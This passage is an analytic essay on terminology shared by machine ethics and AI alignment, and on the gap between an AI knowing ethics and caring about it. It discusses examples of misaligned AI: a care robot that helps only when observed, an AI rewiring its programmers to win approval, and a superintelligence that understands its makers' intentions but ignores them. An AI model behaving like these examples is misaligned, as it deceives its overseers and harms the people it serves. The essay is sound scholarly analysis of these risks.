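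By the definitions of van Lier and colleagues, MedEthEx and EthEl belong to the second option, together with most work on alignment. The two options therefore don't separate machine ethics from alignment, although they seem to. Allen and colleagues set aside the question of whether a machine could really be moral, and only wanted it to act as if it were. A reader who took "artificial moral agent" in the strict sense could conclude that machine ethics had failed because nobody can build a conscious robot, although most machine ethicists were not trying to build one.

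van Lier and colleagues conclude that full alignment is impossible, and that designers should aim to make the remaining failures acceptable. They compare this to building a playground. Children will fall whatever the designer does, so the designer keeps the climbing frames low and the ground soft. This is sensible advice for household robots, whose mistakes people can usually notice and correct. It would not help with the Golem Genie, which accepts no corrections once it has its principles.

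## Everyday words that each side misread: friendly, value, utility, moral agent

"Friendly", "value", "utility" and "moral agent" cause more trouble than obviously technical terms such as "value loading" and "top-down approach", which newcomers tend to look up. Most readers think they already know what the everyday words mean. But each has a technical meaning in one field that differs from its everyday meaning or its meaning in the other field, and careful scholars on both sides assumed the wrong meaning.

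People who answer each other directly can often clear up such misunderstandings. When Allen published his 2011 essay on moral machines, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy objected to its opening words, about machines "capable of following moral principles". Dancy doubted that people themselves decide by following principles, and he wanted machines that pick the most appropriate response to each situation. Allen replied that by "principles" he meant something like rules of thumb, and that "terminology aside" they agreed on several points. He still thought Dancy was too pessimistic in saying that nobody had any idea how to build a machine with such subtle judgment. Dancy answered that he had said this only about machines that follow principles. These three comments settled most of their disagreement. Machine ethicists and Friendly AI researchers rarely had such exchanges.

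### Friendly

The same essay uses "friendly" misleadingly. Right after mentioning techno-optimists who expect friendly machines, Allen wrote that "friendly A.I." would require considerable scientific progress. Yudkowsky agreed that it would. But Allen presented the point as a doubt about the optimists' prediction, so a reader would probably take Friendly AI for a cheerful forecast rather than something engineers would have to achieve.

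Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, warned that "friendly" described outward behavior and did not imply a copy of the human instincts for friendship. The Alignment Forum's entry *friendly artificial intelligence*, most of which dates from 2014, explains that a Friendly AI need not be personable, compassionate or even sentient. It also gives reasons to expect that the vast majority of possible superintelligences would be unfriendly. Friendly AI researchers were no more predicting that AI would be friendly than someone who studies how to build safe bridges is predicting that bridges will be safe.

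In an update to his theory, Yudkowsky (2004) included a "misleading terminology alert" about the terms "artificial intelligence" and "superintelligence". He thought "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. The alert did not cover the word "Friendly", which he kept.

A longer critique, Keiper and Schulman's *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* (2011), appeared in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society. It was a response to Charles Rubin, who had discussed Wallach, Allen and Yudkowsky together in the same journal as writers on machine morality. Keiper and Schulman reported that Friendly AI theorists consider robots "just as likely to be benevolent as malevolent". Yudkowsky's colleagues were much more pessimistic. In a passage quoted in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Muehlhauser and a co-author warned that self-improving AI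 might be "detrimental by default" unless someone first learned how to give it a stable and desirable utility function.

Keiper and Schulman also criticized a definition in Yudkowsky's writing. By this definition, a friendly being does what people ask, except that it does not cause involuntary pain, death, bodily alteration or violation of someone's personal environment, and it tries to do something about these when it sees them. They noted that this nearly matches Asimov's first two laws, which forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them. The main difference is that Yudkowsky wanted the robot to *want* to follow the rules.

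Keiper and Schulman then tried the definition on two cases. In the first, a robot is looking after a child who asks for ice cream. The request seems harmless, but the robot knows the risks of eating fat and sugar, and of eating too little fat. If the robot refuses, the child may be very sad, or may start eating without permission, and then the robot has to decide how much force to use. In the second, an armed robot sees one person about to shoot another and can prevent it only by shooting the gunman. The robot violates the definition whether or not it acts, and the right answer may change if the gunman is a police officer. Keiper and Schulman concluded that Friendly AI theorists had not found a way around the hard questions of ethics but had "just closed their eyes to them".

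Yudkowsky did not mean the definition to be programmed into a robot, so the ice cream case is not a serious problem for it. He often gave a similar short summary, "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", which he said was for his fellow humans, not for a young AI. The section "The Actual Definition of Friendliness" begins on page 177 of his book. In his design, the AI would treat its goals as hypotheses about Friendliness that its programmers could correct, so a robot babysitter built this way could ask the parents about ice cream.

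The gunman case is harder to answer, because people may agree on every fact and still disagree about what matters most. This difficulty does not arise in Yudkowsky's own illustration, a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller only has to find out which side is safer. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not think of any interesting real issue that people had argued entirely in such terms. Keiper and Schulman are right that better predictions would not tell a machine how to weigh one life against another. Yudkowsky later proposed extrapolated volition to handle such disagreements, but nobody has shown that it would work.

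Keiper and Schulman take "friendly" in its everyday sense when they write, "A being lacking longings very similar to our own cannot be our friend." That may be true of friends, but a Friendly AI doesn't have to be anyone's friend.

Chalmers's test separates these disputes fairly well. Without the word "friendly", Allen and Yudkowsky agree that building a powerful machine that reliably benefits people would take a great deal of research. They still disagree about whether a sudden leap to superhuman intelligence is likely. Keiper and Schulman still disagree with Yudkowsky about whether a machine with no needs of its own could understand what people long for. People who used the word in Yudkowsky's sense also disagreed on substance. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard told Muehlhauser that the warning about harm by default was "overly pessimistic about machines learning human values".

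The later change of name to "AI alignment" removed one misunderstanding, but plain words had some advantages. Caplan (2016), an economist responding to a list of Yudkowsky's claims, readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". He found the other statements in the same item too full of jargon to judge, and wrongly assumed that they all meant roughly the same thing. One was the orthogonality thesis, and another was a claim in moral philosophy about whether moral judgments necessarily motivate people.

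### Moral agent

Some writers on the alignment side misread machine ethics in turn. Yampolskiy's *Artificial intelligence safety engineering: Why machine ethics is a wrong approach* (2013) dismissed attempts "to allow machines to make ethical decisions or to have rights". An expanded version, Yampolskiy and Fox's *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, called robot rights "a sub-branch of machine ethics".

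These are proposals about two different things. A *moral agent* can act rightly or wrongly, and in the usual sense can also be responsible for what it does. A *moral patient* is a being that others can wrong, because what happens to it matters for its own sake. Many beings are one without being the other:

| | Moral patient | Not a moral patient |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral agent** | A healthy adult human | A care robot that weighs a patient's privacy against her safety but feels nothing, if "agent" has the machine ethicists' broad sense |
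| **Not a moral agent** | A baby or a dog | A hammer |

Moral patients have rights, such as freedom from cruelty, and moral agents have duties, such as telling the truth. Whether a robot should consider its user's privacy is therefore a separate question from whether people may switch the robot off.

Yampolskiy and Fox use this distinction themselves, noting that people treat children as moral patients but not as moral agents. They may be mistaken, though, to group both kinds of proposal under the name "machine ethics" and reject them together. A reader who knew the field only from their abstracts could easily conclude that machine ethicists wanted to give robots rights. Some writers did defend robot rights, but programs like MedEthEx had nothing to do with the idea.

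Their arguments against robot rights also differ in kind from their arguments against machines that make moral decisions. They want engineers to build machines that do not feel pain or desire freedom, and so have no claim to rights. They add that anyone can copy a machine mind cheaply, so extending human-like rights to such minds would break a political system designed for people. Neither argument is a reason to reject a reminder program that considers its user's independence.

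They oppose moral decision-making by machines on safety grounds. Like Muehlhauser and Helm, they expect a very capable AI to get around any rule placed on its behavior, and they describe goals favoring human welfare as "a tiny part of the space of possible goals". They do not want machines that, like Moor's full ethical agents, deliberate about what is right and reach uncertain answers. Moor did not recommend aiming for full agents either.

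On Himma's strict definition, a moral agent must be conscious, and a conscious machine would quite possibly be a moral patient too. Someone who reads "artificial moral agent" in this sense will therefore expect a discussion of the machine's rights. In Floridi and Sanders's looser sense, a program can be a moral agent without being able to suffer.

Yampolskiy and Fox note that an AI modeled on the human mind might feel pain, which would make some experiments on it unethical. This is one of their reasons for proposing review boards for AI research. The issue also arises within alignment. Dale and Saad mention in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that if some AI systems are moral patients, aligning them might violate their rights, for example a right to some say in forming their own values. If so, a researcher who avoids the subject of moral agents may still have to think about moral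 patients.

If we set aside the terms "moral agent" and "machine ethics", most of the complaint about rights disappears, since few machine ethicists were asking for rights. A disagreement about caution remains. Yampolskiy and Fox say that a machine should never be able to make important moral judgments about people unless we are confident, preferably with mathematical certainty, that its judgments are ones we truly consider ethical. Allen and his colleagues wanted to improve existing machines in small steps, without waiting for such certainty. The two policies could be compatible if the first applied to superhuman machines and the second to hospital robots. It is much less clear which should apply to the systems in between.

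### Utility

In moral philosophy, the word "utility" suggests utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much well-being they produce, but the numbers in a utility function do not have to measure well-being.

A robot might care only about keeping its promises. Its utility function would assign 1 to an outcome in which it keeps its promise and 0 to one in which it breaks it. Suppose this robot has promised to bring a patient her book by noon, and on the way it passes a man who has fallen. Its chance of arriving in time is 0.99 if it carries on and 0.2 if it stops to help.

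EU(carry on) = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

EU(help) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

A robot taking a book to a patient walks past a man who needs help. A utilitarian robot would count the well-being of both people. If having the book on time is worth 1 unit to the patient and help is worth 50 to the man, a utilitarian robot would help the man even if that made the book late.

EU(carry on) = 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

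EU(help) = 0.2 × 1 + 50 = 50.2

This robot stops. Both robots maximize expected utility, and only the second is a utilitarian.

The promise-keeping robot, however, does not perfectly model someone who believes in duty. If its function counts promises kept over its whole working life, it will break one today to keep five tomorrow, which a strict believer in promises would refuse to do. The designer could change the function to score only the promise at stake in the present action. A utility function can therefore imitate several moral theories, though the imitation may take some work and may not be exact.

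Vishwanath and Slavkovik wrote in 2025 that current AI can be argued to be utilitarian "by design" because training adjusts a system to maximize or minimize some quantity. That quantity is accuracy or error in supervised learning, which trains a program on examples with known answers, and reward in reinforcement learning. They define utilitarianism as the kind of consequentialism that sums up an action's consequences in a number, its "utility".

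Because this definition leaves out well-being, it is very broad. A program that learns to tell cats from dogs with as few errors as possible would count as utilitarian. So would the paperclip maximizer, although it would sacrifice everyone's happiness for paperclips. Given von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, anyone with consistent preferences would also count, whether a thief or a saint.

Still, given their footnote, the claim is true, and "can be argued" is modest wording. More importantly, a system that maximizes one number shares a feature of utilitarianism that many philosophers dislike. Like the machine with a fixed penalty for breaking a rule, it treats no action as forbidden in itself. Vishwanath and Slavkovik also allow that designers can add moral norms and constraints to an optimizing system.

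A similar argument published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute starts from the fact that machines have functions, which makes them "necessarily teleological", or directed at some end. It then describes consequentialism as inherently algorithmic, and cites the Andersons' program for hedonistic act utilitarianism as proof that a computer can carry it out. This explains well why engineers find utilitarianism convenient, but it does not follow that whatever a computer calculates is utilitarian. The Andersons' next program, MedEthEx, also calculated, but it let a patient's informed refusal outweigh any amount of harm.

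Confusing utility functions with utilitarianism can lead to practical mistakes. Someone who rejects utilitarianism may reject utility functions for that reason alone, and so overlook designs that score honesty or promise-keeping. A utilitarian may also trust a system because it maximizes "utility", without checking what the system counts as utility.

The claim that AI is utilitarian by design has two meanings, because each side means something different by "utility". It can mean that engineers train AI systems to maximize a number, which is true of most current systems, or that they train them to maximize human well-being, which is generally false. Neither point is controversial once it is stated clearly. Defining the word does not settle whether a machine should ever let a large enough benefit outweigh a moral rule. Utilitarians and their critics disagreed about this long before there were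 computers.

### Value

"Value" is the hardest of the four words because its meaning can change within a single sentence. Duck of Minerva's *the value alignment problems problem* (2017), a post on a blog about world politics, warns that an AI may maximize "a value" at the expense of other "socially useful or even noninstrumental values", because of how people have to specify "a value function" to a machine. To make sense of this warning, a reader has to change the meaning of the word twice. The first "value" is whatever the machine maximizes, the "noninstrumental values" are things good in themselves, and the "value function" is a piece of mathematics.

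Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, studied how alignment researchers use the word "value". They started from four influential papers on training AI systems with human preferences or feedback, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by number of citations, dropped papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two team members read each paper and answered a list of questions about it.

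| What the paper does | Share of papers | How often annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Does not say which group's values to follow | 91% | 80% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Uses some form of utility maximization | 87% | 84% |
| Uses preferences in place of values | 82% | 86% |
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75% |
| Describes values "thinly", without social context | 66% | 53% |
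| Treats values as fixed over time | 53% | 51% |

The last two rows are weak evidence because the annotators disagreed about nearly half of the papers. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85 percent, but the figures they list for 15 questions average about 70 percent. The result for definitions is better, though far from exact.

The choice of papers also affects the results. Training from human feedback treats people's choices as data about what to maximize, so papers that build on it will usually measure preferences and maximize something. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that the figure for utility maximization is not surprising. We can learn from the sample about research that followed this method, but little about Yudkowsky or Bostrom, who wrote at length about what people value and why it is hard to define.

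Some of the papers left values undefined on purpose. OpenAI researchers wrote in 2022 that their method aligned a model with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labelers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of "human values". Others said they did not need to solve the philosophical questions first. Smart and colleagues worry that this postpones the questions until the methods are too established to change. Their worry is reasonable, but a researcher who states the limit openly has not confused preferences with values.

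*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines that aims to express and implement abstract values in different contexts, while balancing the conflicting demands of different groups. This definition explains "alignment" quite fully but leaves "values" undefined.

Preferences are the usual substitute for values. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, observes that alignment strategies tend to assume that preferences are concrete manifestations of values. They often are, but a person who values honesty highly may still pick the more flattering of two answers and then regret it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also objects that preferences leave out the "thick" content of values. Calling an action "cruel", for example, both describes and condemns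 it, while a recorded choice between A and B does neither. The paper further objects that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable, so it treats a sadist's preferences like anyone else's. It proposes that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles, such as assistant, and that people with different values could agree on.

*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already named a similar contrast. *Mimetic* alignment copies what people do or prefer, while *anchored* alignment ties the machine to ethical concepts. A program that copied the decisions of prejudiced hiring managers would be aligned only in the mimetic sense.

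Vishwanath and Slavkovik make a similar distinction between the two fields. In their comparison, machine ethics draws mostly on moral philosophy, while alignment often takes its values from human consensus, with help from political philosophy and voting theory. Both approaches have weaknesses. Philosophers have not agreed on a moral theory, and existing programs seldom implement one fully. A consensus depends on whom the researchers ask, and it changes over time. The comparison is useful, but the boundary is not strict. Extrapolated volition, an alignment proposal, tries to go beyond what people currently prefer, and MedEthEx, a machine ethics program, took its right answers from cases on which ethicists agreed.

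Wallach and the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2020) object in *Moral machines: From value alignment to embodied virtue* that work on aligning superintelligent AI relies on concepts that are convenient for computation, such as utility functions, system goals and preferences. They argue that these concepts have no intrinsic ethical significance, and they consider what engineers may lose by leaving out concepts that do. In their view, we can be sure that a human-level or superintelligent system is safe and beneficial only if it embodies something like virtue or moral character.

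Machine ethicists are right that a utility function has no ethical significance in itself. Alignment researchers can reply that they need terms with this property so that they can describe a machine with terrible goals, and predict what it will do, before anyone decides whether to build it. If "value" could only mean something good, saying that a machine values nothing but paperclips would be a contradiction, and the danger would be harder to state. Yampolskiy and Fox define intelligence abstractly, as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, for a similar reason. They are concerned with what a machine could do to people, however little its mind resembles a human one.

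This reply justifies using neutral words to describe machines, but to choose which machine to build, designers also need words that are not neutral. A kind nurse and a robot that scores a point whenever a patient smiles might make the same choices on most days, so someone who inferred a utility function from those choices would get nearly the same one for both. Calling the nurse "kind" also describes what we expect the nurse to do on an unusual day, such as when a patient needs to hear bad news. A utility function that covered every possible situation would also distinguish the two, but nobody has one for a nurse.

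To apply Chalmers's test, we can replace the phrase "aligned with human values" with three others: the machine does what is good, it does what people prefer, or it gets a high score from a formula based on people's choices. Hardly anyone in either field thinks that these always coincide. Researchers still disagree about how much they differ in practice, and about whether a machine that follows people's considered preferences would be good enough. The limit that Chalmers described applies here. Someone who has to explain moral worth without the word "value" will probably say "good" or "ought", and may have no simpler words to use if those are also in dispute.

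Wallach and Vallor's claim about character does not depend on the word "value". An alignment researcher could agree that utility functions have no moral significance of their own and still deny that a safe machine needs anything like virtue. To make progress on this disagreement, the two sides would have to say how a machine with good character would behave differently from one that had merely learned to score well, and then look for that difference in situations new to both machines.

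## Why knowing ethics is not the same as caring about it

People often know that something is wrong and do it anyway, so a person can have moral knowledge without moral motivation. Machine ethicists and alignment researchers agree that this is true of people. But some of the terms they use for machines, such as "ethical sensitivity" and "understanding human values", could refer to the knowledge, the motivation or both.

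### What moral competence requires

The psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz preferred the term *moral competence* to "moral agency", because they thought discussions of agency mixed too many things together. Malle and Scheutz (2015), in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, divide it into five elements. They don't claim that these make up "true" moral competence, only that ordinary people expect them of one another and will expect at least some of them of robots. They do not sort the elements by whether they need motivation, but their descriptions make it possible to do so, as in the last column here:

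| Element | What the robot has to do | Ability or motivation? |
|---|---|---|
| A system of norms | Know which norms apply where, learn new ones and rank them | Ability |
| A moral vocabulary | Use words for norms, violations, blame and forgiveness | Ability |
| Moral cognition and affect | Notice violations and judge how much blame someone deserves | Ability, with feelings optional |
| Moral decision making and action | Let norms guide its own choices | Both |
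| Moral communication | Express blame, and justify or excuse what it did | Ability |

An example from Malle and Scheutz shows how much moral reasoning a robot could do without caring about morality. Sharon takes a T-shirt out of a store without paying, and about 75 percent of people judge that she did it intentionally. If they learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, they no longer doubt that it was intentional. If they learn that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room, they conclude that it was an accident. To follow this reasoning, a robot needs information about causes, intentions and what Sharon could have done differently, but it doesn't need to care whether people steal. Malle and Scheutz also cite a study of criminal psychopaths as evidence that people can make moral judgments without much feeling.

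Malle and Scheutz think a robot may have to communicate its moral judgments with suitable intensity, because one that coldly announced how much blame a man deserved for hitting a child could upset the people around it. But a robot could learn to sound concerned without caring, as swindlers do. A good swindler needs every element in the table except the one about letting norms guide one's choices.

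Malle and Scheutz recognize that knowing norms is different from acting on them. They point out that young children notice many norm violations but have trouble fitting norms into their own plans. The children lack a skill, though. Malle and Scheutz say much less about an agent that has the skill but no inclination to use it, probably because they assume designers will build the norms into how the robot selects its actions.

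Malle and Scheutz come closest to the subject of caring when they discuss empathy. Michael LaChat had argued earlier that a moral robot must be able to feel the pain of others. They answer that few people would insist on this if the robot's decisions reduced pain by some other means. Designers can therefore study the behavior that people treat as a sign of caring, such as paying attention to someone, giving their needs priority and helping them. They don't have to invent a special "caring state".

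Alignment researchers don't require feelings either. When they say that a paperclip maximizer cares about paperclips, they mean only that it acts to produce more of them. So both fields define caring by what a machine does, and can differ only in which situations they count. A care robot might help its patient whenever her family can see, and neglect her when nobody can check. Malle and Scheutz's account nearly matches that of the alignment researchers if "caring" covers every situation the robot could meet. But a clever enough machine could satisfy a definition based only on observed behavior without caring at all.

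Machine ethicists had good reason to concentrate on ability. In a 2014 interview with Kevin Stacey of Brown University, Malle imagined a cancer patient who begs a medical robot for more morphine when the supervising doctor can't be reached. Even if its designers had made the patient's good its firm goal, the robot would be dangerous if it didn't know which norms applied and how to weigh them.

### Loosemore's argument

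Some alignment researchers also wrote as if the problem were a lack of knowledge. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, Yampolskiy (2012) described the common fear of superintelligent machines "too dumb to possess commonsense". If people told such a machine to make everyone happy, it might kill everyone so that nobody was unhappy, or surgically fix smiles on people's faces. He called this lack of common sense in a superintelligent machine a paradox.

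The AI researcher Richard Loosemore thought it was a reason to reject the scenarios altogether. His main example was an AI that is told to maximize human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. In an early version of his argument, he wrote that a machine too confused to see the difference would also not know which end of a weapon to point at its enemy. The argument has two premises that hardly anyone disputes and one that carries all the weight:

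1. An AI that people cannot stop must be extremely intelligent.
2. An AI that intelligent would understand what its makers meant by their instructions.
3. An AI that understood what its makers meant would not act against it.
4. Therefore, no unstoppable AI will harm people by taking their instructions too literally.

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) defends the step from understanding to action. He argues that a highly intelligent AI would know its own reasoning can fail, because its abstract terms may be unclear, its probabilities may be wrong and it has to cut its searches short. Suppose its programmers tell it that the drip plan violates their intentions and must be the result of an error. To go ahead, the AI would have to treat its conclusion as beyond doubt while knowing that its conclusions can be wrong. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility",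 and thinks that an intelligent machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more of the context into account. In the paper he says that it would make itself safe, while in a version for an online forum, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he says that it would "(probably)" become safer.

The argument treats two kinds of mistake as one. The AI might be wrong that a drip would maximize pleasure, which would be a mistake by its own standard. Or the programmers might have been wrong to make pleasure its goal. Their protest is evidence of the second mistake, but whether that evidence affects the AI's choice depends on its goal.

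Suppose the drip would produce 100 units of pleasure and an ordinary improvement in people's lives 60, and the AI is 99.9 percent sure that its makers don't want the drip. If its utility function counts only pleasure, that knowledge doesn't enter the calculation:

EU(drip) = 100

EU(ordinary improvement) = 60

A second AI has the same beliefs, but its utility function refers to what its makers intended. It counts the drip as 100 if they wanted it and −1,000 if they did not:

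EU(drip) = 0.001 × 100 + 0.999 × (−1,000) = −998.9

EU(ordinary improvement) = 60

Both machines may be equally aware that they can be wrong, but only the one whose goal refers to its makers' intentions rejects the drip. More intelligence would make that machine surer of its choice but would not change the other machine's choice. Loosemore is therefore right about machines like Bostrom's value learner, which treats a protest as evidence about what its goal is, but he is wrong to extend the conclusion to every intelligent machine.

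Loosemore makes a better point about "checking code", which compares the AI's plans with the programmers' stated intentions. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that must check before acting would rewire anyone without checking first. The answer depends on the design. If the AI is built to maximize the programmers' approval, rewiring them is an effective way to do it. If the AI may do nothing until they approve, the check works like Arkin's governor, and rewiring them first would violate it. A strong optimizer might still ask in a way that makes them likely to agree.

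Loosemore also objected that the scenarios assume a machine with explicit goal statements and a logical reasoning engine. He noted that nobody had built a general intelligence of that type, while about seven billion people had minds of another type, which choose an action by balancing many weak constraints at once. Language models are much closer to this second type, so he was right to doubt that the first was inevitable. But a mind of the second type can still understand what others want and act against it, as some people do when they cheat others.

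### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

In 2013, Rob Bensinger replied to the early version of Loosemore's argument in an essay supporting the research program of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. In the essay, a man wishes for a superintelligence to fulfill his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. Bensinger concludes that the machine knew what the man meant and didn't care, because a superintelligence can't have been too stupid or too weak to grant the wish, and nobody built it to hate him.

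Bensinger starts by distinguishing an AI's model of the world from its goals. The model improves as the AI learns, and a superintelligence's model would include human values, probably in more detail than people could describe them. The goals determine which possible futures the AI tries to bring about. An AI can therefore know what people value without its goals giving that any weight.

In the scenario Bensinger had in mind, programmers write a "seed", a less capable AI that improves itself into a superintelligence. They have to choose the seed's goals before any machine understands human values well enough to help them, and the superintelligence still acts on those goals. If the programmers chose badly, it could explain exactly what they got wrong, but it would have no reason to correct the error, since by its current goals there isn't one.

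Bensinger argues that programmers can't avoid specifying the right goals by telling a seed AI to adopt them once it is smart enough to know what they are. The programmers would have to turn this instruction into code, and the code would need a criterion for "the right goals". A slightly wrong criterion would lead the machine to change itself into the wrong thing, and programmers who had a correct one would already have solved the problem that the instruction was meant to avoid.

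The genie "doesn't care" only in the sense that it is indifferent to the intention behind its code. It cares a great deal about the goal in the code and pursues it exactly, so it isn't disobedient.

Bensinger also gave reasons to expect people to learn to build intelligent machines before caring ones. Intelligence is useful for almost any goal, but kindness is useful for few. It is also easier to reward a program for writing better software than for giving better answers to moral dilemmas, because there is no agreed test for those answers.

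His reply refutes the inference that an AI will act on what it understands. Its point about time depends more on how people build AI. Unlike the programmers of a seed AI, the developers of a language model can write a constitution in words the model already understands, but they still have to get the model to follow it.

The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* makes the same distinction with an analogy. Natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction. People who learn this do not suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent, because understanding that purpose does not make them adopt it. The agenda argues that an AI might likewise work out what its designers intended without being motivated to pursue it, so the designers must deliberately build it to do so.

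The analogy shows that an intelligent being can understand the process that shaped it without sharing that process's "goal". It is weaker evidence of how often this will happen with AI. Natural selection has no intentions, which is why the agenda puts "goal" in quotation marks. Unlike natural selection, AI developers can explain what they intend to the system they are shaping and test it for signs that it has the wrong goals, though with uncertain success.

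### Internalism, externalism and the amoralist

Philosophers have their own version of this debate. *Motivational internalism* is the view that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation to act on it. Other motives can outweigh that motivation, so an internalist can accept that people give in to temptation. *Motivational externalism* is the view that someone can make the judgment without being motivated at all, and that any motivation comes from something else, such as a desire to do what is right.

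The test case is the *amoralist*, such as a woman who finds a wallet, says she ought to return it, and can explain why, but feels no inclination to do so. Externalists such as David Brink think such a person could exist and mean what she says. Internalists usually deny that her judgment is sincere or complete. R. M. Hare suggested that people like her use moral words in inverted commas, so that "I ought to return it" means only that most people would say so. Michael Smith compared the amoralist to a blind person who has learned to apply color words correctly with the help of an instrument. Philosophers disagree about whether the blind person has really mastered those words.

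Externalists have no special difficulty explaining an artificial amoralist, a machine that makes correct moral judgments but lacks the desire that would connect them to its actions. Internalism may appear to rule out such a machine and to imply that any machine that truly understood ethics would be at least somewhat inclined to be good.

But an internalist can say that the same machine makes no moral judgments, because it has no motivation to act on them, and that it only predicts, with great accuracy, which actions people will call wrong and what reasons they will give. This ability alone is enough to make Bensinger's genie dangerous. This form of internalism changes what we may call the machine's state of mind but does not make its behavior any safer, and the dispute between internalists and externalists about the genie is largely verbal in Chalmers's sense.

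If internalism is true, builders who hope that moral understanding will bring motivation with it cannot conclude from a machine's good answers to moral questions that it has made a moral judgment, since an excellent predictor would give the same answers. The builders would have to establish the motivation some other way before crediting the machine with the judgment.

Smith's own view, which is harder to dismiss, is that people who judge an action right are motivated to do it unless they are practically irrational, as someone with severe depression might be. If this is true of all reasoners, and if a superintelligence would be practically rational in the same sense, then its moral judgments would motivate it, contrary to the orthogonality thesis. But Smith means more by "rational" than skill at finding means to ends, so someone would have to show that making a machine better at prediction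 and planning also makes it rational in his sense. Müller and Cannon debated a similar question with Häggström.

A contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) approached the matter through Hume's Law, the principle that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. On this view, an AI that is to do its own moral reasoning needs a framework for it, in addition to an accurate model of reality and an ability to plan. This is right, but Hume's Law is about inference, so it doesn't explain why the amoralist, who has already concluded that she ought to return the wallet, still keeps it.

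### What machine ethicists can answer

The best reply from machine ethics comes from virtue ethics, the tradition that judges people by their character. Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness. A clever person is good at reaching any goal, good or bad. A practically wise person also has good goals, and Aristotle thought nobody could be practically wise without being good. So for a virtue ethicist, a machine that knows what kindness requires but is indifferent to it has not fully learned about kindness. Wallach and Vallor had practical wisdom in mind when they called for machines that embody virtue.

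Aristotle's concept of cleverness is fairly close to what alignment researchers call optimization power. Virtue ethicists could therefore say that they distinguished knowing from caring long before anyone worried about AI alignment, and chose to reserve the word "wisdom" for the combination. That is a good defense against the charge of confusion, but including motivation in the definition of wisdom doesn't help anyone build a machine with that motivation.

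Moor can make a similar reply, because his full ethical agent has consciousness and free will as well as moral knowledge. But his standard example was a normal adult human, and normal adults sometimes do things they know to be wrong, so a full ethical agent could too.

Few machine ethicists claimed that moral knowledge would be enough. J. Storrs Hall came closest when he suggested that more intelligent machines might be more moral than people. Moor did not say precisely where an explicit ethical agent would get its desire to do right. Malle and Scheutz distinguished judgment from action but did not say how to recognize a robot that only acted as if it cared.

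The Andersons did not mistake knowing ethics for caring about it. MedEthEx advised a person, who decided whether to follow the advice, and EthEl's designers themselves connected the learned principle to the program's actions. Allen and Wallach wanted machines that behaved as if they were moral, so they too would have counted a machine that judged well but acted badly as a failure. Loosemore made the mistake most clearly, but he was an AI researcher attacking alignment arguments, not a machine ethicist.

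### The dispute over GPT-4

In 2023, the argument resumed among people who all accepted that knowing and caring are different. Many readers had asked whether Yudkowsky and others at MIRI should become more optimistic now that OpenAI's new GPT-4 could answer moral questions sensibly. The usual reply was that MIRI had doubted only that an AI would care about human values, not that it would understand them. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this reply left something out.

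Matthew Barnett's argument depends on separating three achievements:

| Achievement | What it means | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding values | The AI's model of the world contains what people value | It may lie about this or stay silent |
| Identifying values | People have a usable function that tells them how good an outcome is | No AI may be trying to bring the good outcomes about |
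| Caring about values | The AI acts to bring the good outcomes about | It may care about other things as well, or stop caring in new situations |

*Value identification* is the problem of pointing out which outcomes are good, in a form that people could in principle give a machine to maximize. Barnett argued that MIRI had long described this as a hard problem in its own right. In a 2017 talk, the MIRI researcher Nate Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, and first explained the flood by saying that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. In a 2016 paper, Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

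Barnett wrote that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person, and that people could see its answers. He thought they might soon be able to use such a model as an adequate "human value function". He claimed that one part of the alignment problem had turned out easier than MIRI had suggested. He said he was not claiming that GPT-4 cared about human values, that MIRI had expected AI not to understand them, or that alignment was easy.

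Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He distinguished getting something into an AI's preferences from getting it into its predictions, and said the second helped with the first only as much as smooth ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. Barnett objected that he had not attributed the view Yudkowsky was denying to him, and other readers pointed out that GPT-4 was not a superintelligence. Barnett's objection was right. Knowing that someone believed a superintelligence would understand people isn't enough to know what they expected of the weaker systems that would come before it, or whether people could make use of those systems.

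Soares replied that the hard part of identification was finding concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", meaning that the results stay good when a very powerful system pursues them as far as it can. He did not think it was hard to know that one should call an ambulance when a woman is in labor and the car has a flat tire. He did not think ordinary people could state robust concepts directly either.

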